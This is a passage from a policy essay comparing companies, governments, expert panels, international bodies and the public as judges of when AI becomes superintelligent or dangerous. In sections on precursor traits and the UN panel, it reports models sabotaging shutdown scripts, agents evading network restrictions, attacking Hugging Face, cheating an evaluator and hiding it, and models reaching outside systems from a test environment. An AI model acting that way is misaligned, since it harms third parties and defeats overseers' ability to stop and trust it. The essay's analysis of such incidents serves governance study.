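On the day he signed the renaming order, Trump also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of six companies: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

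1. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and makes sure that they do not hack into or access systems in unintended ways.
2. A separate internal team checks that this monitoring works and that staff fix the problems it reveals.
3. An independent outside auditor assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

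None of the four layers sets a level of ability, such as superintelligence, at which a company has to slow down. The auditor judges whether a company's controls work, not whether its models still resemble ordinary technology. A company could build a system far beyond human ability and still comply fully if its monitoring worked and it dealt with the problems it found.

The accord is also voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as formalised self-regulation in response to a run of safety failures. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility. The text allows that laws or regulations might follow.

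Officials have since pressed companies to keep one of the promises. In October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the heads of three other offices, including the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. According to Hashim and colleagues, the Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. The accord sets no penalty for missing the deadline. But the commission can already act against firms that deceive the public, so a company that publicly promises an audit and never has one takes some legal risk.

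### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, want Congress to set a limit on AI and prohibit anyone from exceeding it. The 3 September announcement from Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, described their bill as a way to stop "AI oligarchs" from building machines that people cannot control. They presented the bill on 23 September (ABC News, *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI*, 2026), but it has not become law.

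Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines artificial superintelligence in two ways, and a system that meets either definition is illegal under the act. The first definition covers systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that can easily be modified to do so. The second covers systems that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

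The first definition is much broader than Bostrom's, because a system only has to match people, and only in many fields. The summary does not specify which people. If the standard is the median skilled adult, the definition is close to Level 2 on Morris and colleagues' scale.

The models of late 2026 might already qualify, given their results in mathematics and on Humanity's First Exam. A defence lawyer could point to their failures at Epoch AI's office work. A court would have to decide, without help from the definition, whether mathematics, programming and general knowledge make up "a broad range".

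The words about modification widen the definition further. Changing the test software was enough to raise GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 sharply, and that is surely an easy modification. A developer would therefore have to consider what its model could do with any simple addition a customer might invent after buying access.

The second definition addresses the danger more directly, but nobody can safely run the decisive test, as is also true for biological weapons. Testers would need proxies, such as attacks on simulated networks or attempts to deceive volunteers. "Undermining" a government is also a loose standard, since a model that produces convincing political propaganda might meet it.

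Another bill in Congress uses a stricter definition. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* summarises a Senate proposal for a federal programme to assess artificial superintelligence and plan for extreme cases, with nationalisation among the options. To meet the definition, a system would need three properties at once, which the table lists. The last two columns show whether a simple program and the leading models of December 2026 would meet each definition.

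| Source | Meaning of superintelligence | Spam filter | Leading models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renaming order | Everything that federal law defines as AI | Yes | Yes |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | Matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, or could disempower humanity | No | Arguable |
| Risk Evaluation bill | Works alone for long periods in open-ended settings, matches or exceeds people in most domains, and could modify itself to escape control | No | Doubtful |

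### Precursor traits and present models

Sanders and Casar's bill also covers systems that are not yet superintelligent but have "precursor" traits listed in the bill. *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, objects that AI already in use has these traits by the sponsors' own account, so the bill would punish present AI for what future AI might do.

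The sponsors' summary gives two examples of dangerous capabilities, subverting shutdown commands and conducting unauthorised cyberattacks, and current models have shown both. In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, found that OpenAI's model o3 sometimes sabotaged a script meant to switch it off, even when it was told to allow the shutdown. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in 2026, and Mascellino mentions four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission after reaching the internet from a test environment.

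Reason is right that such traits already exist. But rules about them do not punish only imagined harms, because an unauthorised attack on another company's computers has already happened. On Kapoor and Narayanan's scale, a rule against models that hack without being told to is therefore fairly ordinary. Reason's objection is stronger against the permanent ban, which rests on a forecast about systems that may not exist yet.

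According to the summary, a new federal agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, and would supervise destruction only for superintelligence itself, which partly answers Reason. A company whose model resisted shutdown might therefore be able to retrain it rather than destroy it. Removing the ability to attack computers would be much harder, because an AI that helps programmers needs the same knowledge to find and repair security flaws. The agency would probably have to accept models that could carry out an attack but reliably did not. According to Reason, Casar also said in November that a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, was a priority for the next Congress. That ban would avoid the question of what counts as human-level ability, but legislators would still have to decide how much of the research AI may do before the ban applies.

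The new cabinet-level agency would apply all these definitions, and a board of AI experts would only advise it. Advanced AI development would stop until the agency existed and had written rules for reviewing models, so companies would be the first to interpret "advanced", when they worked out whether they had to stop. They would have strong reasons to be careful, because individuals who tried to evade the prohibitions could go to prison for up to 20 years and companies could face a "corporate death penalty". US courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for ordinary people to know what it forbids, and a phrase such as "a broad range of domains or tasks" would be open to challenge on that ground.

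Gary Marcus, who is usually sceptical of the industry's claims, supports an AI agency and could accept a pause of several years. But in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) opposes the bill because he thinks a permanent ban by one country goes too far. The bill's sponsors want the United States to seek international agreements and use export controls, but the domestic ban would not wait for other countries to agree.

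### Bills that judge one model at a time

Congress can control dangerous models without defining superintelligence. Hashim and colleagues compare three bills from late 2026 that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require tests of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by two Democrats and a Republican in the House, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them, even internally. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would both leave testing to independent organisations.

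Under these bills, an official has to judge whether a particular model is too dangerous to release, not whether AI in general has stopped being ordinary. That question is easier to answer because testers can test a model on specific tasks, but it can be too narrow. Ten models might each pass and still, together, speed up AI research faster than the regulator can keep up with.

The SAFE draft would fill part of this gap by giving new powers to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main AI testing body. The centre could make companies limit how fast their models' abilities grow or the resources used to develop them. It could also require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim thinks this would in effect let the centre ban fully automated AI research.

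Most of the draft's measures would take effect only 18 months after it became law, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once. At METR's latest rate, time horizons would double five times in 18 months, from 27 hours to about 860, or roughly five months of full-time work. The trend may slow, but legislators can't count on that when they write the tests.

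### How the European Union designates a model

The European Union already has a working procedure for deciding when an AI model needs stricter rules. Under the AI Act, these rules apply to general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", the risk that the most capable models could cause serious and widespread harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The European Commission, the EU's executive, makes the decision in several steps.

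1. **Presumption.** If a model's training compute exceeds the legal threshold, the law presumes that the model has "high-impact capabilities" and so poses systemic risk.
2. **Notification.** The provider, meaning the company that puts the model on the European market, has two weeks to tell the Commission.
3. **Rebuttal.** The provider can argue that this model is an exception because of its particular characteristics. The burden of proof is on the provider, and if the Commission finds the argument inadequate, the stricter rules apply.
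4. **Alert.** A scientific panel of independent experts can send the Commission a "qualified alert" about a model, with its reasons. The Commission may act on the alert but does not have to.
5. **Designation.** The Commission can also designate a model that is below the threshold, or one that nobody has notified, either after an alert or on its own initiative.
6. **Reassessment.** Six months after a designation, the provider can ask the Commission to reconsider if it has new and objective reasons.

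When deciding whether to designate a model, the Commission considers the criteria in an annex to the law: the model's size, its training data and compute, its benchmark results, how independently it can act, which tools it can use and how many people use it. The law presumes that a model has a large effect on the market if at least 10,000 registered businesses in the EU can use it.

DeepSeek-V3, a strong model whose training compute stayed below the threshold, shows why the fifth step is useful. If a company offered a similarly efficient frontier model in Europe now, the scientific panel could alert the Commission, which could designate the model based on its abilities and number of users. Compute then serves as a quick first filter, and officials can add models it misses and remove models it wrongly includes.

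The procedure cannot show that AI has become transformative, because the AI Act measures "high-impact capabilities" against the most advanced models of the time. There will always be a most advanced model, even if progress stops. If every leading model became ten times as capable, the list of designated models might hardly change, although their effects on society would. The Commission can identify the most advanced models, but the law does not require it to assess how much they have improved.

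The Commission can now enforce these rules, so companies can no longer treat a designation as mere paperwork. The compute threshold has not changed since legislators set it in 2024.

### Who can change the definition

Any fixed definition becomes outdated, so it matters who can revise it. In the EU, the Commission can change the compute threshold, add benchmarks and amend the annex through a delegated act, which does not require a new law. This lets it respond to better training methods within months. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, each have three months to object and can extend that by another three. The change takes effect only if neither objects.

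California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the law's definitions of a frontier model and of the developers it covers. The department only advises, and the legislature has to pass any change. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance if a definition will apply to them, how simple it is to use and whether outsiders can check the result. These are sensible conditions for a legal rule, but they favour definitions based on training compute over those based on tests of ability.

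New York's law creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write regulations. A regulator can usually fill in details that a law leaves open, but it can't change a number written into the law unless legislators gave it that power. Such an office can therefore change what developers must report sooner than it can change which developers must report. Illinois focused on checking compliance instead. Its law, signed in July 2026, requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. An auditor can report that a company has broken the rules but can't decide which models the rules cover.

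| | Who proposes a change | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | The Commission | Parliament or the Council, by objecting in time |
| California | The Department of Technology, every year | The legislature, by doing nothing |
| Federal definition of Super Intelligence | The president's science adviser | Congress, by doing nothing |

The last column affects speed more than the first. Busy legislatures do not act on most proposals, so an outdated definition stays in force by default in California and Washington, whereas in Brussels a change stands by default once the Commission has made it. The Brussels arrangement suits a technology whose training methods improve every year, but it gives more power to unelected officials. California's is safer if the main worry is that a regulator will gradually extend its own authority.

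### Legal force and political motives

Governments have two advantages that AI companies lack. A ministry or commission can order a company and its rivals to hand over evidence, delay a release or pay a fine, so a company that stops does not simply fall behind the others. Voters can also remove the politicians who chose the rule. Elected officials are ordinarily free to disagree with one another, as Newsom and Lieu did when they rejected the federal vocabulary, while a company's employees can seldom overrule their chief executive.

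Governments' limited expertise is a weakness that can be partly fixed. Officials know less about a new model than its developer does, and they will probably always see it later. Government evaluators inside companies, as in the SAFE draft, would reduce that delay. They would need salaries competitive with those at the companies they inspect, and the authority to report conclusions their own ministers dislike.

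Political motives are harder to deal with, because a determination has consequences that politicians care about. A government that wants its companies to lead the world has a reason to avoid finding their best model dangerous. According to Inside the Suits, Trump said on *60 Minutes* in November that he did not mind guardrails as long as they didn't leave the country "in a deep second position". A government that wants emergency powers has the opposite incentive and might announce a transition on weak evidence. The renaming order involved no danger or new powers, yet it became a test of political loyalty within weeks.

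Written procedures limit this problem but do not remove it. In the EU, the law sets the criteria before a case arises, the provider can argue against the classification, the Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, and a company can challenge a decision in court. A commissioner who wanted to protect a European company could still ignore an alert from the scientific panel, but the experts would know that they had sent it. In the US, a company that disagrees with the NSA's classification of its model cannot see the benchmark the agency used, and neither can voters.

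## Expert panels, international bodies and the public as the judges

Panels of independent scientists have less to gain from a particular answer than companies or governments do, and they publish their reasons. But they cannot stop a training run, so their influence depends on whether anybody acts on what they write.

### Two scientific panels

The older of the two main international panels writes the International AI Safety Report. Countries that attended the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Bletchley, England, requested the report. The British government commissioned it, and its secretariat is in Britain's AI Security Institute, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award, chairs the panel. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated one adviser, but the panel's expert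 writers had full discretion over the content of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The advisers give only technical feedback, and the project endorses no particular policy, according to the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025).

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026 for three-year terms. The members come from all five UN regional groups, serve in a personal capacity and promise not to take instructions from any government. They must write an annual report and can add shorter briefs on urgent subjects. They may inform policy but not prescribe it, and their mandate excludes military AI. The panel therefore cannot assess whether AI has transformed warfare, even though the standard example of a technology that irreversibly changed one domain, nuclear weapons,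 is a military one.

Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, and the panel's first report cites the International AI Safety Report. Governments should therefore not treat the two reports as independent opinions when they agree.

Both panels mainly review existing research, and neither can demand access to an unreleased model. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) observed in its preliminary report that even government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share. It wrote that without independent testing like that for medicines and aircraft, assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill. The evaluators who now work inside Anthropic and OpenAI see much more than the panel does.

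### What the panels have found

The UN panel came close to judging whether AI is ordinary when it called AI "not simply another emerging technology". Its reasons were that people took up AI in months rather than decades, that AI industrialises mental work, and that a few companies and countries control it. But the panel did not compare AI with a stated criterion. Its main evidence of fast adoption is ChatGPT's early growth, which Narayanan and Kapoor would call deployment rather than diffusion. The panel itself makes a similar distinction between access to AI, adoption and diffusion.

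The panel also said it could not draw confident conclusions about, among other questions, whether AI's help with single tasks will raise productivity across the economy and how AI will affect employment. Danish data showed almost no effect on jobs, hours or pay, unlike the American figures for young workers. The panel therefore called AI transformative without finding that it had passed the economic test for transformative AI.

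Both panels have had trouble keeping up with AI progress. In February 2026, the International AI Safety Report said that existing systems lacked the abilities needed for a loss of control, though they were improving in relevant areas. The UN panel wrote its preliminary report in about three months and published it on 1 July. The report cites a study in which the length of software tasks AI could complete doubled every four to seven months. By November, METR put the doubling time at 3.6 months.

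The UN panel reacted faster to the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. It published an unedited brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, on 21 September, about two months after OpenAI disclosed the attack. The brief drew on the two companies' disclosures, an investigation by METR and wider research. The agents had got round network restrictions, communicated between runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it.

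In the panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), Bengio says that three conditions for losing control had occurred together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. It gave no probability or date for a severe case and made no recommendations, but it warned that stopping these agents did not guarantee that people could control more capable ones.

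Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) reject this framing in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. They argue that the agents did what OpenAI had built them to do. OpenAI gave them a fixed goal and weakly enforced rules, so harmful shortcuts were the logical result. In their view, the panel blamed the model for the company's carelessness and gave too little weight to legal liability, which would justify action without relying on a contested theory of catastrophe.

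They are right that a court could hold a company responsible without deciding whether superintelligence is near. But the panel also said the immediate lesson was that basic security had been neglected, so the two sides disagree more about how to interpret the facts than about the facts themselves. A company can be careless with a system that is also hard to control. Still, measurement cannot replace the judgement involved in choosing which incident to study and how to classify it.

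The UN panel will present its first comprehensive report to governments in New York in May 2027. Those governments are not obliged to respond. The EU's scientific panel also only advises, but it can send its alerts to an authority with legal powers.

### An international authority

In May 2023, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed a global body with such powers. They wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that we would probably need "something like an IAEA for superintelligence efforts", referring to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities.

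The new authority would supervise every project above a threshold of capability, or of resources such as compute. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and restrict how they deployed and secured their models. These rules would not apply to projects below the threshold. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever suggested that companies could begin voluntarily and that individual countries could follow. They gave no number for the threshold, and Altman and Brockman still had not given one when they proposed limits on superintelligence in November 2026.

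The nuclear comparison has two weaknesses. IAEA inspectors can weigh uranium and seal containers, but they would have no comparable way to measure a model's ability. Enforcement would be even harder. When a country breaks its nuclear safeguards agreement, the IAEA can refer the case to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto. Companies in those two countries develop almost all the leading general-purpose models, so an AI authority with the same structure could not compel either country to comply.

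In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence, propose a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. They would also track AI chips, check how owners use them, and prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer or makes violations harder to detect. People could keep using existing AI.

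Nobody would have to determine when AI becomes superintelligent, because the limit is far below that point. Meta used about 38 times the compute limit to train Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, and DeepSeek used more than three times the limit for DeepSeek-V3. Scher and colleagues accept many false alarms to reduce the chance of missing the arrival of superintelligence. Anyone who thinks false alarms do lasting damage will find that tradeoff unacceptable. Someone would still have to decide when it was safe to lift the ban.

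### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI at two summits in autumn 2026. At the White House on 24 September, Xi called for safeguards to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted curbs (The Business Times, *'Under human control': Xi urges AI safeguards at White House summit*, 2026). The White House then announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" between the two countries, to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The leaders also agreed to create a channel for AI safety. Analysts interviewed for ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) saw a danger common to both countries but expected competition to hinder cooperation.

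The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, just after the United States had tightened its restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump said they had discussed superintelligence with great interest, without going into a definition. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) notes that, in the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

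The most specific promise came from the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who told CNBC the next day that both leaders wanted people always involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Voice of America did not find the promise in any written statement from the talks.

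The written record therefore consists mainly of each government's own account of the meetings. No public joint text seems to define superintelligence, set a threshold or name anyone to apply one. Both governments made a firmer promise earlier, in November 2024, when they recorded in writing that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That promise covers only one decision, but each government can cite the other's written commitment to it.

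Terminology could cause confusion in any future joint text. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that, according to the White House, both leaders agreed to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Some readers might then take a joint promise to control "super intelligence" to cover all AI, as in US government usage, while others might take it to cover only machines that nobody has built yet.

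### Recessions and epidemics

Other fields have official bodies that decide when conditions have changed. In the United States, a committee of economists at the National Bureau of Economic Research, a private nonprofit, dates recessions. It defines a recession as a significant decline in economic activity that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months. The committee weighs several measures, such as employment and real incomes, without a fixed formula. Statisticians often revise their first estimates of these measures, so the committee waits until it is confident that it won't have to change its decision.

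On 1 December 2008, the committee announced that the economy had peaked in December 2007. By then the investment bank Lehman Brothers had collapsed. The year's delay did little harm, because nobody had to wait for the announcement before acting. Congress had already passed a stimulus in February and a bank rescue in October.

An equally careful committee for AI would give historians a date they could trust, but it would be too slow to be a good trigger. At METR's latest rate, time horizons grow about tenfold in a year. If the committee took about a year, as the economists did in 2008, it would announce that models had reached 27-hour tasks when they could already do tasks of about 270 hours.

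The World Health Organization (WHO) decides much sooner. Its director-general can declare a "public health emergency of international concern" after hearing from a committee of experts. The event must be extraordinary, threaten other countries through the spread of disease, and potentially require a coordinated response. Because the criteria use words such as "potentially", the director-general can declare an emergency before anyone knows how bad the outbreak will be. When the director-general declared the Covid-19 emergency on 30 January 2020, WHO knew of only 98 cases outside China.

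The World Health Organization's director-general alone decides whether to declare an international health emergency, so a split advisory committee cannot block the decision. In July 2022 he declared one over mpox although his advisers had not reached a consensus.

WHO has made both kinds of error. Critics accused it of exaggerating the threat from the 2009 swine flu, which was milder than many had feared, and of waiting too long over Ebola in 2014, when more than 900 people had died before it declared an emergency. An early declaration also doesn't guarantee an early response. WHO's recommendations do not bind governments, and many did little in February 2020, after it had declared Covid-19 an emergency.

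The right balance between accuracy and speed depends on the announcement's consequences. The economists can wait because their date changes nobody's obligations, while WHO has to act on partial evidence because an infection spreads while it deliberates. A body that determined whether AI had become dangerous would be closer to WHO's position, at least if AI was speeding up AI research. It would also need a way to withdraw a false alarm. WHO has one in its committee, which meets again within three months of a declaration and advises whether the emergency should continue.

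### One line or several levels

In January 2020, a week before WHO declared Covid-19 an emergency, its advisers were divided over whether it should. They complained that the choice was "binary" and asked WHO to consider an intermediate level of alert.

WHO's member countries later added a higher level of emergency. Since September 2025, the director-general has been able to declare a "pandemic emergency" for a disease that is spreading widely, or is likely to, and threatens to overwhelm health systems and seriously disrupt society and the economy. The director-general can still declare an ordinary emergency for outbreaks that don't meet those criteria.

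Levels would help with AI for the same reason. METR's figure of 1.97 for the speed-up at Anthropic came from one private indicator. With a single threshold at 2, the company would fall just below it and face no consequences, but a tiny change in the method would trigger all of them. If there were levels at 1.5, 2 and 3, the company would have reached the lowest one, which might require monthly reports to a regulator. An error of one level would then matter much less than a wrong answer to a single yes-or-no question.

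People can also learn to ignore low levels. From 2002 to 2011 the US government used five colours to grade the threat of terrorism. The national level never fell below yellow, the middle colour, and the warnings gave most people no guidance on what to do. A scale works better when each level gives a specific body a specific duty, and when officials can lower the level.

### The case for asking the public

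The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, published on 22 October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both "strong public buy-in" and a broad scientific consensus that developers will build it "safely and controllably". The signatories include Bengio and Hinton.

The argument for public consent is that nobody can opt out of a world with superintelligence the way a patient can refuse a risky operation. If superintelligence might kill people or take away their livelihoods, they have a claim to be asked, whether or not they ever use AI. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever accepted much of this in 2023, when they wrote that people around the world should democratically decide on the bounds for AI systems.

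However, the statement's two conditions are criteria without a proxy, a trigger or a judge. "Broad consensus" could mean agreement among two thirds of AI researchers or nearly all of them, and "strong public buy-in" could refer to Americans or to the whole world. Scientists may also find it hard to agree that a system is controllable before anyone has built one like it. The experts in Field's survey were far from agreement even on whether advanced AI would try to preserve itself.

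Most Americans favour caution in polls about AI. In a survey of 2,000 adults that the Future of Life Institute commissioned in autumn 2025, 64 per cent thought nobody should develop superhuman AI, either ever or until it is proven safe and controllable. Only 5 per cent supported fast development with little regulation. The institute campaigns on the issue, but independent pollsters have found similar attitudes. In a Gallup survey published in September 2025, 80 per cent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development, while 9 per cent put speed first. Both surveys are more than a year old and predate the attack on Hugging Face and the mathematical results of 2026, so opinion may have changed.

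The wording of a question affects the answer. The 64 per cent combines people who would accept superhuman AI after proof of safety with people who would never accept it, and the two groups would disagree once there was proof. Few people will object to waiting until something is safe, and the question leaves out what they might lose by waiting and what a rival country might do. In 2023 the polling company YouGov found 58 to 61 per cent support for a pause on some AI research, depending on the wording. The research group Rethink Priorities found 51 per cent with its own version of the question. A majority supported the pause each time, but if a law had required 55 per cent support, YouGov's results would have met the threshold and Rethink Priorities' result would not.

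Another objection is that most people know too little about AI to judge it. Many respondents may never have thought about superintelligence before being polled, and the US government's new name for AI makes confusion more likely. The objection is not decisive, because experts also underestimated recent progress, though by less than the public did.

A citizens' assembly partly answers both objections. Organisers choose people by lot so that the group resembles the population in age, sex, region and education. The members hear experts from several sides, question them, discuss the matter over several weekends and vote. Ireland used an assembly of 99 citizens and a chair to consider its constitutional ban on abortion. The members recommended a change in 2017, and 66 per cent of voters chose to repeal the ban in a referendum the following year.

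Belgium convened 60 randomly chosen citizens in 2024 to discuss AI in the European Union, focusing on its general place in society. No government appears to have asked such an assembly whether anyone should build superintelligence. An assembly would also have weaknesses, since the organisers would choose the experts and write the question, and people in one country cannot consent for people in another.

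### Measures and acceptable risk

Separating the questions resolves much of the dispute over experts and the public. Experts can settle whether AI has reached an already defined threshold, such as a prediction loss of 0.70 or a doubled pace of research. They may need to give a range instead of a single number, and they may disagree about method, but evidence can in principle show that one of them is wrong. A poll cannot settle such a question, because a model able to attack a power grid would still be able to do so if 70 per cent of voters believed otherwise.

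Experts have no special authority over how much risk is acceptable. Suppose a panel agreed that building an AI system carried a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe and a good chance of curing several fatal diseases ten years sooner. A healthy 20-year-old might want to wait, while a 60-year-old with one of those diseases might want to go ahead. They disagree because they have different things to lose, so a better estimate of the risk would not make them agree.

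Setting a threshold involves both technical and political questions. Testers can estimate how often a model helps a novice past a difficult step in making a pathogen, but how many successes should block a release depends on how people weigh that danger against the model's benefits. Scientists who choose the number are making part of a political decision, even if they present it as technical. Politicians who dispute the test result because they dislike the consequence are wrongly treating a technical question as a political one.

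### Comparing the judges

The possible judges still differ greatly in their access to models, though governments have begun to catch up with the companies. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the US government's request, so that its capabilities could be assessed before the public launch in July. No international body has that kind of access, and the public depends on what the others disclose.

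| Judge | Access to information | Independence | Speed | Legitimacy | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | Best: their own models and training records | Low: profit and competition | Hours to weeks | Low: the public did not choose them | Full, but only over their own models |
| Governments | Growing: some test models before release | Mixed: no models to sell, but political motives | Days by emergency order, years by new law | High where voters can remove them, but only at home | Greatest: can compel every company in their territory |
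| Expert panels | Published research and what developers share | Fairly high, though members choose what to emphasise | About two months for a brief, a year for a full report | High on facts, low on acceptable risk | None |
| International bodies | Little now; a treaty could add inspections | Depends on member states, above all the US and China | Days once they exist, years to create | Broad but indirect | Only what states grant them |
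| The public | Least: relies on the other four | High, but open to campaigns and loaded questions | Days for a poll, months for an assembly | Highest on acceptable risk | Indirect, through elections and referendums |
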